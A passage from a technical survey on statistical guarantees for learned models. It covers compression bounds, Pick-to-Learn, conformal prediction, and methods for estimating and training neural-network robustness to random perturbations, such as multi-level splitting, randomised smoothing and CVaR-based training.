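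An engineer who can still draw scenarios can use the result in reverse. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) describes a procedure in which the engineer guesses the number of support scenarios, draws enough scenarios for that number, solves the problem and then checks the guess against the actual number.

### From support constraints to compressed data

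The 28 points on the ball's surface are a compressed version of the data, because the same ball can be rebuilt from them alone. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth had introduced compression schemes to machine learning in 1986 to show that a model that depends on few of its training examples is likely to have a low error rate.

Campi and Garatti (2023), in *Compression, Generalization and Learning*, combine that idea with their own work on scenarios. They consider any rule that selects a subset T of a dataset D, and require that the rule select the same T from every dataset that contains T and is contained in D, a property they call preference. The ball has this property because removing interior points does not change which points determine it. They bound the probability that a new example would change T. If every wrongly predicted example would change T, this is also a bound on the error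 rate.

The formula is almost the same as before, with N in place of N + 1 and a sum that stops at N − 1. For the ball it again gives 6.71%. But the theorem does not need convexity or a limited number of variables. It also drops the wait-and-judge theorem's assumption that the support constraints alone always reproduce the solution. Repeated data can break that assumption. If two identical points lie on the ball's surface, removing either one leaves the ball unchanged, so neither counts as a support constraint.

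Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026) give a short proof in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*. Suppose no two examples are identical. Let q(k, m) be the probability that, given m examples, the rule selects exactly the first k and a new example would change this selection with probability above ε(k). The proof needs only two facts.

- For each m, the sum of C(m, k)·q(k, m) over k is at most 1, because it adds the probabilities of outcomes that cannot occur together.
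- q(k, m + 1) ≤ (1 − ε(k))·q(k, m), because the additional example must leave the selection unchanged, which has probability below 1 − ε(k).

The probability that the bound is wrong is the sum of C(N, k)·q(k, N) over all k below N. The second fact gives q(k, N) ≤ (1 − ε(k))^{N−m}·q(k, m) for every m from k to N − 1. Combining this with the equation that defines ε(k) gives

C(N, k)·q(k, N) ≤ (β/N) · Σ_{m=k}^{N−1} C(m, k)·q(k, m)

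After summing over k, the first fact implies that each of the N values of m contributes at most β/N, so the total is at most β. Paccagnan and Tirlea construct an example, using random numbers between 0 and 1, in which the probability of error is arbitrarily close to β. A better result therefore needs a further assumption or a different trade-off between values of k. *Improved Compression Bounds for Scenario Decision Making* (2025), for instance, obtains a sharper bound when the size of the compressed set has a known upper limit.

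Many models make mistakes on their training data, and k must include these too. If the compressed set has eight examples and the model is wrong on three others, k is 11. Garatti and Campi (2026), in *Learning by Compression*, prove that the error rate is at most k/N plus a margin that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, the same rate as for estimating the probability of a fixed event. The 2023 margin shrinks slightly more slowly when k grows with N. This does not conflict with Paccagnan and Tirlea's result, because the new margin is the same for every k, so it is looser when k is small.

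After Vidyasagar brought learning theory into control in the 1990s, the compression theory took ideas from control into learning theory. Campi and Garatti present it as the product of some fifteen years of work on scenarios. But learning theorists already knew the preference property as stability, and Campi and Garatti trace the property's roots to a 1974 book by Vapnik and Chervonenkis.

### Pick-to-Learn

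Support vector machines compress their data naturally, because a few training examples determine the boundary. Most methods for training neural networks do not. Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti (2023), in *The Pick-to-Learn Algorithm*, solve this by wrapping a loop around any training method:

1. Start with an initial model and an empty set T.
2. Among the examples outside T, find the one that the current model handles worst. In classification, this is the example whose correct label receives the lowest probability.
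3. If the model classifies that example correctly, stop.
4. Otherwise, move the example into T, train the model on T, and return to step 2.

Deleting an example that the loop never picked would not change any step, because that example was never the worst one available. The procedure therefore has the preference property. A new example that the final model gets wrong would have changed T, so the size of T bounds the error rate.

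Paccagnan and colleagues tested the procedure on MNIST, training a network to separate handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The network had about 1.2 million parameters, and each of 60 training sets had only 1,000 images. They compared the procedure with two other ways to obtain a guarantee. The test-set method holds back some images to measure the error rate. PAC-Bayes methods train a probability distribution over models, and their bounds depend on how far that distribution moves from an initial one. The table gives averages for β = 0.035, with the true error rate estimated from 10,000 other images.

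| Method | Upper bound on error rate | Measured error rate | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-to-Learn | 14.3% | 7.2% | 2 min 1 s |
| Test set | 12.9% | 7.9% | 5 s |
| PAC-Bayes | 17.7% | 8.8% | 4 min 1 s |

Pick-to-Learn produced the most accurate model, but its bound was about twice the measured error rate. The test-set method was much faster and gave a tighter bound. Each row uses the division of the data that gave that method its best average bound. For Pick-to-Learn, this meant training the initial model on half the images and applying the theorem to the other half. Someone with a single dataset who tried several divisions and kept the best bound would have to split β among them.

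The advantage was larger in an artificial regression problem with 200 examples, where an error meant missing the true value by more than 0.1. Pick-to-Learn had a bound of 17.2% and a measured error rate of 6.4%, against 25.0% and 17.3% for the test-set method. Part of the gain probably came from the loop's choice of examples, since ordinary training does not directly optimise for predictions within 0.1 of the true value.

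*Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to control problems, including some that require a controller to keep a system within safe limits. The theorem allows any training algorithm, so it covers the nonconvex designs that the original scenario approach excluded. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) extends compression bounds to real-valued losses, which can reflect the size of an error as well as its frequency.

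### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a trained model's predictions a guaranteed success rate. In its most common form, the user holds back M examples, called the calibration sample, and gives each a score that measures how badly the model's prediction fits it. The threshold is the score in position (1 − ε)(M + 1), counting from the smallest and rounding up. A new example from the same source is equally likely to take any of the M + 1 positions among the scores, so its score is at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − ε. With M = 99 and ε = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If the score is the error in a predicted temperature and the threshold is 2 degrees, the user can report each prediction as a range of plus or minus 2 degrees.

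O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, show that choosing this threshold is a scenario problem with one variable. The user discards the r largest scores and finds the smallest threshold that is at least as large as every remaining score. The average violation probability is then (r + 1)/(M + 1), which is 5% in the example, where r is 4. They also use conformal prediction to recover the limit of n/(N + 1) on the average violation of a fully supported scenario design.

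The standard conformal guarantee averages over the calibration sample as well as the new example. It does not limit the failure rate of the particular threshold that the user has calculated. Scenario theory gives a second guarantee for that threshold, which holds with confidence 1 − β:

P( failure rate of this threshold > ε ) = Σ_{i=0}^{r} C(M, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^{M−i}

This is the binomial formula for one variable and r deleted scenarios, and it is exact if the scores have a continuous distribution. The next table applies both guarantees to 99 held-out scores.

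| Threshold | Average failure rate | Chance that this threshold fails more than 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95th smallest score | 5% | 44% |
| 98th smallest score | 2% | 3.9% |
| Largest score | 1% | 0.6% |

As in predictive control, a limit on the average may be enough for a company that calibrates a new threshold every day, but a manufacturer that calibrates a medical device once needs something closer to the last row. O'Sullivan and colleagues also quote a simpler formula from the conformal literature for the second kind of guarantee. Limiting failures to 5% with 99% confidence requires more than 900 held-out examples under that formula but only 90 under the exact one, the same number as under the 1990s formula for testing a controller fixed in advance.

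O'Sullivan and colleagues believe theirs is the first formal connection between the two fields, which suggests that the similar formulas arose separately. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) extends the connection to more general designs that discard scenarios, but describes this step as mainly interpretive in value. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) combines the methods in practice, using conformal prediction to calibrate an approximate ranking of examples for the Pick-to-Learn loop.

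### New examples and altered examples

Wait-and-judge, compression bounds and conformal prediction all concern new data from the same source as the sample, whereas robustness to perturbation concerns changes around one input. If a digit classifier has a certified error rate of at most 14.3%, its user knows roughly how often it will fail on new digits, but not whether a small change to the pixels would make it misclassify a particular 7 that it now classifies correctly. The certificate also does not apply if an attacker or a faulty camera alters the incoming images, because they no longer come from the original source.

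A researcher can combine probabilistic guarantees with worst-case design by changing the definition of a violation. In *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025), a violation occurs when the model fails on an example under any action in a stated set of adversarial actions. Each training example contributes several constraints, and the risk is the probability of a violation on a fresh example. Scenario theory bounds this risk by counting the training examples that determined the model.

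## 2018 to 2021: measuring how often a neural network fails under random perturbation

Adversarial training and formal verification are both concerned with whether any perturbation within a radius γ can change a network's answer. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) instead estimated how likely a random perturbation is to do so. Proving that no adversarial example exists is NP-hard, and the exact methods of the time could not handle ordinary image classifiers. Knowing only that an adversarial example exists also doesn't distinguish a network that fails for one perturbation in a billion from one that fails for half of them, a difference that would matter to a car manufacturer deciding whether a vision system is safe to use.

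### The probability of a wrong answer

Let z be an input, c the class that the network assigns to it, and δ a random perturbation drawn from a perturbation distribution. The network gives each class i a score fᵢ and answers with the highest-scoring class. The margin function is

s(δ) = max over i ≠ c of [ fᵢ(z + δ) − f_c(z + δ) ]

It reaches zero when another class draws level with c, so Webb and colleagues measure robustness by

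P( s(δ) ≥ 0 )

This is the violation probability of a fixed design, with s in place of g and δ in place of ξ. Probabilistic robustness is one minus this probability. Definitions differ slightly in what counts as a failure. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, compares the new answer with the network's original answer, as Webb and colleagues do, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compare it with the correct label. A network that gives every version of an image the same wrong label has a robustness of one on that image by Zhao's definition and zero by the definition in *PRBench*.

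In their experiments, Webb and colleagues mostly drew perturbations uniformly from the set in which no pixel changes by more than γ. If that set contains no adversarial examples, the failure probability is zero. The probability can also be zero when adversarial examples exist, because they may lie in a subset with zero volume, like the unstable polynomials that random sampling missed in control theory.

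### Why plain sampling is not enough

The obvious way to estimate the probability of failure is to draw random perturbations and calculate the share that cause an error. If the true probability is one in a million, a million draws have a 37% chance of containing no failures. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the probability takes about 100 million draws, each requiring a run of the network.

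Failures on images can be far rarer than this. Suppose a network fails only when each of 100 pixels lies in a particular tenth of its range. The perturbations that cause failure then make up 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the volume, so random draws will almost certainly never find them, although an attack that follows the network's gradients might.

### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Multi-level splitting, which Kahn and Harris described in 1951, writes a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. Webb and colleagues used an adaptive version that sets the levels as it runs. It draws N perturbations, calculates s for each, and keeps the 10% with the highest values. The lowest value among those kept becomes the first level, which a random perturbation reaches with a probability of about 10%.

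The algorithm then copies the survivors until there are N again and moves each copy by many small random steps. With a uniform distribution, it rejects any step that leaves the permitted set or takes s below the current level. The moved copies are roughly a fresh random sample of the perturbations above that level. The algorithm again keeps the highest tenth and repeats the process until the level reaches zero. The estimate is the product of the shares that passed each level.

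For example, suppose s is normally distributed with mean −5 and standard deviation 1. The table shows the levels that a very large sample would produce.

| Stage | Level for s | Share reaching it from the previous level | Running estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.72 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 2 | −2.67 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 3 | −1.91 | 10% | 0.001 |
| 4 | −1.28 | 10% | 0.0001 |
| 5 | −0.74 | 10% | 0.00001 |
| 6 | −0.25 | 10% | 0.000001 |
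| 7 | 0 | 28.7% | 0.000000287 |

No stage has to estimate a probability below 10%, even though the final answer is about one in 3.5 million.

The small steps account for most of the network runs. With 10,000 perturbations and 1,000 steps for each, the settings that Webb and colleagues used most, every new level takes 10 million runs. The example takes about 60 million runs and would have a standard error of 7.5% if the moves worked perfectly. Plain sampling would take about 620 million runs to reach the same precision. Splitting's advantage grows quickly as failures become rarer. For a probability of one in a trillion, splitting takes about 110 million runs and plain sampling about 90 trillion.

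If no perturbation causes a failure, the level never reaches zero, so the algorithm would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report a probability of zero, which is a statistical judgement and not a proof.

### What the experiments found

Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of the network could be violated and the other 328 could not. Splitting classified all 500 correctly in about three seconds per property. Plain sampling took about three minutes per property and missed eight of the 172, even with ten billion draws for each property.

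They then tested larger networks on images, where no exact answer was available. Splitting agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to work. On a network with about two million parameters, splitting took five to fifteen minutes per estimate, compared with about an hour for plain sampling.

Another experiment measured a digit classifier's robustness to random perturbation during training designed to make it provably robust at γ = 0.1. The network was already mostly robust at that radius before this training began. Robustness improved at γ = 0.2, but at γ = 0.3 it began to decline after about 20 passes through the data. The training method's own certification procedure ran out of memory at both larger radii, so only the estimated probabilities showed this difference.

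The minimum probability in that experiment was about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, small enough for splitting to detect the failures in the 100-pixel example if s rises steadily towards them. Splitting can still miss an isolated pocket of failures surrounded by low values of s, because it discards perturbations that start nearby. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be unsuitable against a capable adversary, who needs only one adversarial example, however rare.

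Their estimates also come without a stated confidence level. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave this as their reason for not using the method.

### Turning worst-case bounds into probabilities

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, obtained a guarantee by analysing the network's equations. Existing verification methods could already find a linear function that never exceeds the correct class's lead over a given rival, for any perturbation within the radius:

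lead ≥ μ + aᵀδ

Here μ is the value of the bound for the unperturbed input. In the worst case, every pixel moves by γ in the most harmful direction, so the lead is certain to stay positive if μ > γ·Σⱼ|aⱼ|. If the changes to the pixels are independent, symmetric about zero and never larger than γ, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the lead stays positive with probability at least 1 − ε whenever

μ ≥ √(2 ln(1/ε)) · γ · √( Σⱼ aⱼ² )

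This is the same margin as in Nemirovski and Shapiro's simplified Bernstein bound, which Ben-Tal and colleagues had used for classifiers with uncertain inputs. Weng and colleagues also give a formula for normally distributed noise, which amounts to the deterministic equivalent of 1963. The new step was to apply these formulas to a linear bound on a neural network.

For a digit classifier with two layers of 1,024 neurons, the average certified radius rose 76%, from 0.0316 in the worst case to 0.0556 at a probability of 99.99%. For a fixed linear function with 784 equal weights, the radius would grow 6.5 times. The gain was smaller for the network, whose linear bound has to hold throughout the permitted set and becomes looser as the radius grows. Lowering the required probability from 99.99% to 5% raised the radius only to 0.0582, which suggests that the linear bound was the main limitation.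 For a seven-layer network on colour photographs, the gain at 99.99% was 11%.

### Testing whether failures are rare enough

A user with a safety limit may not need to know the exact failure probability. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) therefore tests whether the share of harmful perturbations is at most a threshold ρ. The algorithm returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − β if the share is at most ρ, and "no" with at least that probability if the share exceeds ρ + τ, where τ is a small tolerance. It only needs to run the network on random inputs, so it works for any architecture.

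The algorithm saves samples by running easier tests first and narrowing the comparison only when the answer remains unclear. It divides β among the successive tests. For example, if the limit is 10% and the true share is 30%, a rough estimate is enough to reject the network. With τ = 0.001 and β = 0.01, this takes 4,246 draws.

Baluta and colleagues calculate that estimating the share directly would take 55 million draws at this tolerance. In their digit experiments with ρ = 0.0001, the algorithm used 80,424 on average, or 687 times fewer. Part of this difference comes from a loose formula for the direct estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, which control engineers used in the 1990s, gives 9.2 million draws, so the difference is closer to a factor of 115.

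The method handled much larger networks than formal verification could. On five image classifiers with 15 to 50 million hidden units, it gave a definite answer in more than 98% of cases, with a time limit of 2,000 seconds per image. ERAN, a leading formal verification tool, ran out of time on all five.

Baluta and colleagues also compared random perturbations with attacks. For each image, they found the largest radius at which their test accepted the network with ρ = 0.001, and the smallest radius at which projected gradient descent found an adversarial example. The average correlation between the two radii was 0.86. Random sampling can therefore help rank inputs by how easy they are to attack, but it does not show that an attack will fail at a given radius.

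### Random noise with a worst-case guarantee

Randomised smoothing also runs a network on randomly perturbed inputs, but it certifies the answer against every perturbation within a radius. To do this, it replaces the original network with a smoothed classifier, which returns the class the original network gives most often when normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ is added to the input.

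Suppose the original network gives class c with probability p under this noise, where p is above 1/2. Cohen and colleagues prove that no perturbation shorter than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. An attacker who moves the input by δ also moves the centre of the noise. Among all networks that give class c with probability p around the original input, a linear classifier with its boundary at right angles to δ loses the most from this move. Its probability of giving class c falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 1.16.

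The work on uncertain inputs had shown that a linear classifier resists normal noise with a given probability if and only if it resists every perturbation in a ball. The theorem extends this guarantee to the smoothed version of any network, but the original network may still have adversarial examples within the radius.

The probability p has to be estimated, so the certificate has a small chance β of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and β = 0.001. The largest radius they could certify, when every copy received the same label, was 3.8σ. A million copies would raise this to 4.3σ. One smoothed classifier labelled 67% of ImageNet test photographs correctly, and 49% were both correct and certified at radius 0.5. Certifying each image took 110 seconds.

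Zhao excludes randomised smoothing from probabilistic robustness because smoothing is meant to find a radius within which there are no adversarial examples. The two are still related in practice. Baluta and colleagues point out that a network with few harmful perturbations can be a better starting point for smoothing than one whose nearest adversarial example is further away.

### Estimators in use in 2025 and 2026

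Zhao's guide lists 15 papers from 2019 to 2024 that estimate probabilistic robustness or related measures. Six use plain sampling, often with a bound such as Hoeffding's. Plain sampling is adequate when failures are not too rare. For rare failures, Tit and colleagues published a more efficient variant of splitting in 2021. In 2023 they published a faster method that uses the network's gradients to guide the random steps. Webb and colleagues had suggested that using gradients would probably help.

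Splitting remains a standard comparison. *SCARCE* (2026) uses handwritten digits to test a new estimator against subset simulation, a version of splitting that also aims to keep a tenth of the sample at each stage. The paper checks the results with a million plain draws per image. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the input space into safe and unsafe regions to calculate a guaranteed range for the probability. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) treats the network as a black box and estimates an upper bound on its mean squared error under random noise.

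All of these methods depend on the choice of perturbation distribution. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* that users rarely know this distribution, and that uniform or normal noise is usually just an illustration. They take the lowest robustness over a family of distributions, which is the same idea as an ambiguous chance constraint. If the family contains every distribution on the permitted set, one of them puts all its probability on the most harmful perturbation, and the measure becomes ordinary worst-case robustness. In practice, they search among mixtures of normal distributions. The result is more cautious than a standard estimate, but it is not a guaranteed lower limit because the search may miss the worst distribution.

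### Which earlier work did these papers use?

Webb and colleagues drew on rare-event statistics. They cite Kahn and Harris's 1951 paper on particle transmission and a 2011 paper by Guyader and colleagues on the adaptive method. They also thank the machine learning researcher Sebastian Nowozin for suggesting splitting. They cite nothing on chance-constrained optimisation.

The same is true of the other two early papers. Weng and colleagues' 33 references are mainly about adversarial examples, network verification and probability theory, and do not include Webb and colleagues' paper, which had appeared a month earlier. Baluta and colleagues cite Webb's work and statistical model checking, which tests software and other systems by random simulation. They also cite Abraham Wald's 1945 paper on sequential tests, in which the data collected so far determine whether to collect more. The formulas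 in PROVEN match those for chance constraints because both come from the same probability theory, and there is no sign of borrowing in the citations.

PRBench calls Webb and colleagues' paper one of the earliest on probabilistic robustness, which fits the history better than the view, common in later papers, that it was the source of the idea. Wang and colleagues credit it with the first formal definition, and *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) credits it with introducing the concept. However, Weng and colleagues cite studies of classifiers under random noise from 2016 and early 2018, Shivaswamy and colleagues had measured the share of an uncertain input's ellipsoid that a classifier misclassifies in 2006, and Stengel and Ryan were counting unstable plants in 1989. Webb and colleagues' clearest contribution was a practical way to estimate very small failure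 probabilities in neural networks.

The work from 2018 to 2021 measured the probability of failure in networks that were already trained, whereas chance-constrained optimisation uses that probability to choose the design. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents probabilistic robustness as a framework proposed in a 2022 paper, which made resistance to most perturbations a goal of training.

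## 2022: training networks to resist most perturbations

In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) present their training method as a middle course between two existing ones. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on unaltered examples, but small perturbations can easily mislead the resulting networks. Adversarial training guards against the worst perturbation in the ball, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered images. For some model classes, no finite number of examples is enough to learn the worst-case task, even though the ordinary task is learnable.

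### What the authors took from older fields

Robey and colleagues acknowledge that the idea is old. From operations research, they cite the 1958 paper on heating oil and Miller and Wagner's work on joint constraints. From control theory, they cite Campi and Garatti's 2008 theorem and the predictive controllers of Schildbach and colleagues, among others. They also name smoothed analysis, from the theory of algorithms, as a forerunner. They argue that in all these fields, a few rare events cause most of the performance loss and added complexity in worst-case designs.

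There was also some personal contact with the control engineers. Three of the four authors worked in a department of electrical and systems engineering. In his doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey thanks Manfred Morari, a co-author of the Schildbach paper, for advice.

They borrow only two tools: replacing a maximum with a quantile, and using CVaR as a substitute for that quantile. For the second, they cite Rockafellar and Uryasev, and Nemirovski and Shapiro. They do not use any scenario bound, although they cite the paper that contains the best-known one. The binomial bound would not have applied to a neural network, because its training problem is not convex. Their algorithm also draws new perturbations at every step, so there is no fixed list of sampled constraints for the final network to satisfy.

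They do not cite the closest earlier work in machine learning. Webb, Weng and Baluta and their colleagues had estimated the same probability, and Shivaswamy and colleagues had trained classifiers with a chance constraint on each input.

Smoothed analysis began as an explanation of why the simplex method works so well. This method solves a linear programme by moving from corner to corner of the feasible region. It is fast in practice, but researchers have constructed problems on which it takes exponentially many steps. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, measured its running time by

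max over inputs z of E[ time to solve z + σg ]

where g is normally distributed noise, scaled to the size of the input. An opponent chooses the problem, and then chance alters it slightly. They proved that for one version of the simplex method this quantity grows only as a power of the problem's size and of 1/σ. The slow problems must therefore be rare even among their near neighbours. As σ shrinks to zero the measure becomes worst-case analysis, and for very large σ it becomes an average over random problems.

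Spielman and Teng take the worst input and average over the noise. For probabilistic robustness, Robey and colleagues instead take a high quantile over the noise and average over the inputs. No adversary chooses the noise in either approach, which Spielman and Teng justify by pointing out that most real problems come from data that is already noisy.

### From the largest loss to a quantile

For one input z with label y, the largest loss in the ball is the smallest number t that no loss exceeds. Adversarial training therefore minimises the solution of

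minimise t subject to L(θ, z + δ, y) ≤ t for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ γ

Robey and colleagues draw δ from a perturbation distribution on the ball and allow the condition to fail for a share ρ of perturbations:

minimise t subject to P( L(θ, z + δ, y) ≤ t ) ≥ 1 − ρ

The solution is the value at risk of the loss at level 1 − ρ, which they call the ρ-essential supremum. Training minimises its average over the data:

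min over θ of E[ VaR( L(θ, z + δ, y); 1 − ρ ) ]

Suppose the loss on one image is 0.1 for 99.5% of perturbations and 6 for the other 0.5%. Adversarial training uses the largest loss, 6. With ρ = 0.01, the quantile is 0.1, so the rare failures don't affect the new objective. With ρ = 0.001, the quantile is 6, the same value adversarial training uses.

The objective is easiest to interpret when the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The quantile for an input is then 1 if more than a fraction ρ of perturbations cause an error, and 0 otherwise. Minimising the average quantile over inputs is the same as maximising ProbAcc(ρ), a measure Robey and colleagues introduced. ProbAcc(ρ) is the share of inputs for which the network classifies at least a fraction 1 − ρ of random perturbations correctly.

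Each input thus has its own chance constraint, but the network may violate some of these constraints, and training only tries to keep the number of violations low. Charnes and Cooper studied a similar aim in 1963, maximising the probability of reaching a target.

Shivaswamy and colleagues had used almost exactly this objective in 2006. They required the slack variable for each input to be at least as large as the support vector machine's loss with probability 1 − ε. The smallest such slack is the 1 − ε quantile of the loss, so minimising total slack plus the usual penalty on large weights meant minimising the average quantile plus that penalty. They had a formula for the constraint with a linear classifier and normal noise, but no such formula exists for a neural network.

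At ρ = 0 the quantile becomes the largest loss, ignoring any that occur with probability zero. This can be lower than the true maximum, for the same reason that random sampling could not find the unstable polynomials on a slice with no volume. Robey and colleagues also state that ρ = 1/2 gives the average loss when the perturbation distribution is symmetric. This holds only if the losses are symmetric too. For example, if δ is a single number spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the loss is δ², the median loss is 0.25 and the mean is 0.33. The thesis omits the claim about ρ = 1/2.

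Other researchers had already looked for objectives between the average and the worst case. In *Robustness between the worst and average case*, Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021) proposed raising the loss to a power q, averaging, and then taking the q-th root, so that the largest losses count for more as q grows. Tilted empirical risk minimisation uses (1/t)·ln E[e^(tL)], which behaves similarly as t grows. Robey and colleagues object that neither q nor t has a clear relationship to the robustness of the result, while ρ is the share of perturbations that may fail.

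The objection is a little too strong for the second method. At most a share ρ of perturbations can have a loss above (1/t)·(ln E[e^(tL)] + ln(1/ρ)), by the argument behind the Bernstein approximation. This links t to a share of perturbations, but only through an upper limit that may be loose.

### Training on the most damaging samples

A quantile is awkward to minimise because it is neither convex nor smooth. Robey and colleagues replace it with CVaR, the average loss over the worst share ρ of perturbations:

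min over θ of E[ min over τ of { τ + (1/ρ)·E[ L(θ, z + δ, y) − τ ]₊ } ]

The inner average is over perturbations and the outer one is over the data. In the example with losses of 0.1 and 6, half of the worst 1% of perturbations have a loss of 6 and the other half 0.1, so CVaR is 3.05. The network already satisfies the chance constraint on this image, but training will continue to penalise the rare failures.

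Nemirovski and Shapiro accepted that extra caution to get a convex problem. A neural network's loss is not a convex function of its parameters, so here only the inner problem, finding τ, is convex. The benefit of CVaR here is that an algorithm can follow its gradient, though it is not guaranteed to find the best network.

The paper's text mistakenly gives the quantile as F⁻¹(ρ), where F is the cumulative distribution function of the loss, and the thesis repeats the error. With ρ = 0.01, F⁻¹(ρ) would be the loss that 99% of perturbations exceed. The correct expression is F⁻¹(1 − ρ), which agrees with the paper's definition and algorithm.

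The algorithm keeps a value of τ for each image and handles a batch of training images as follows:

1. Draw M random perturbations of each image and calculate the network's loss on each one.
2. For each image, find the share of these losses that are at or above τ, divide it by ρ, and subtract the result from 1.
3. Multiply that number by a step size and subtract it from τ.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until there have been T rounds.
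5. Calculate the gradient of [L − τ]₊ with respect to θ, average it over all the images and perturbations, divide by ρ, and move θ a small step in the opposite direction.

The number in step 2 is the slope of the CVaR formula with respect to τ, so step 3 moves τ towards the quantile. In step 5, perturbations with a loss below τ contribute nothing, so the network learns only from the most damaging samples. This method finds those perturbations by random sampling, whereas an attack algorithm would search for them.

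Robey and colleagues used M = 20 and a step size of 1 for τ. With ρ = 0.1, τ stays the same when two of the 20 losses are at or above it. If there are five, the slope is 1 − 0.25/0.1 = −1.5 and τ rises by 1.5. With ρ = 0.01, twenty perturbations are too few to locate the worst 1%. τ would stay the same only if a fifth of a sample were above it, so it rises by 4 when one loss is above it and falls by 1 when none are. These are large movements, since a loss of 4 on the usual scale means the network gives the correct label a probability of less than 2%.

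This may explain why larger values of ρ in training tended to produce higher ProbAcc, even when the test allowed only 1% of perturbations to fail. Robey and colleagues call this finding surprising and suggest that training is unstable when ρ is small.

They chose ρ for their main results by cross-validation over eight values from 0.01 to 4, and remark that it can be larger than one in practice. Above 1, ρ is no longer a share, and the slope in step 2 is always positive, so τ keeps falling. Once τ is below every loss, step 5 gives all 20 perturbations equal weight, and the method becomes ordinary training on randomly perturbed images with smaller steps. If cross-validation selected such a value, CVaR contributed little to the result.

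According to the abstract, the method has a "considerably lower computational cost" than adversarial training, which is hard to reconcile with the settings. Ten rounds with 20 perturbations each require 200 evaluations of the network per image, while a ten-step attack requires ten evaluations and ten gradients. When Zhang and colleagues later timed both methods, one pass through the training images took 61 seconds with CVaR and 30 with adversarial training.

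### Robustness at almost no cost in high dimensions

Robey and colleagues prove two theorems that support their approach. The first concerns a simple problem in which each input consists of d numbers and belongs to one of two classes. The classes have means μ and −μ, and the inputs are normally distributed around these means with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The perturbations are drawn uniformly from a ball of Euclidean radius γ, which is smaller than the length of μ.

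Suppose a linear classifier labels an input correctly and the input lies at a distance m from the boundary. The perturbations in the ball of radius γ that change the label are those that move the input at least m towards the boundary, and they form a cap cut off the ball by a plane. The input breaks the chance constraint if this cap contains more than a share ρ of the ball's volume, which happens when m is less than v, the distance from the centre at which a cap contains exactly a share ρ. Resisting all but a share ρ of the perturbations in this ball is therefore the same as resisting every perturbation in a ball of radius v. The 2006 work on uncertain inputs contained the same equivalence for normal noise.

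When d is large, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, and the movement in any one direction is roughly normal with standard deviation γ/√d. This gives

v ≈ γ·Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ)/√d

When ρ = 0.01 and the input is a small colour photograph with 3,072 pixel values, v is 2.33γ/55.4, or about 4% of γ. The theorem states that, for any fixed ρ above 0 and up to 1/2, the difference between the best linear classifier's rate of broken constraints and the best possible ordinary error rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The difference does not shrink at ρ = 0. Robey and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression with normally distributed data.

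The next table shows this calculation for two equally common classes, with γ = 1, a mean of length 2 and d = 3,072. An input counts as a failure if more than a fraction ρ of perturbations cause an error. The ordinary error rate is 2.3%.

| ρ | Effective radius v as a share of γ | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 0.01 | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| One in a million | 8.6% | 2.8% |
| One in a billion | 10.8% | 2.9% |
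| 0 | 100% | 15.9% |

Robey and colleagues conclude that the conflict between robustness and accuracy disappears in high dimensions once a designer ignores even a tiny share of perturbations. In this example, however, the best classifier is the same in every row. With equally common classes, the best boundary lies halfway between the means whatever ρ is. Relaxing the requirement therefore does not produce a better classifier. It only stops counting failures that an attacker could still cause, on almost 16% of inputs. (If one class is more common, the boundary does move, but for these values of ρ it moves only slightly.)

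The table also gives reason to doubt that ρ is a useful control for moving between the average and the worst case. Any value a user might choose gives an effective radius of around a tenth of γ or less. Raising the radius to half of γ would require ρ below about 10⁻¹⁹⁰, which no sampling method could train for.

In their experiments, Robey and colleagues limit the change to each pixel instead of the perturbation's total length. Under this limit, the penalty for resisting random noise stays roughly constant as pixels are added, but it is still small compared with the penalty for resisting the worst case. For a linear classifier that weights all 3,072 values equally, resisting 99% of uniform perturbations requires about 2.4% of the margin needed to resist all of them.

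### Fewer training examples for some classes of model

The second theorem is about how many examples a learner needs. It assumes that losses are 0 or 1 and that the perturbation distribution has a density covering the whole ball. For any small threshold ρ₀, Robey and colleagues construct a class of models for which learning at ρ = 0 requires a number of examples proportional to log(1/ρ₀). At ρ₀ or above, the number does not depend on ρ₀ and matches what ordinary learning requires.

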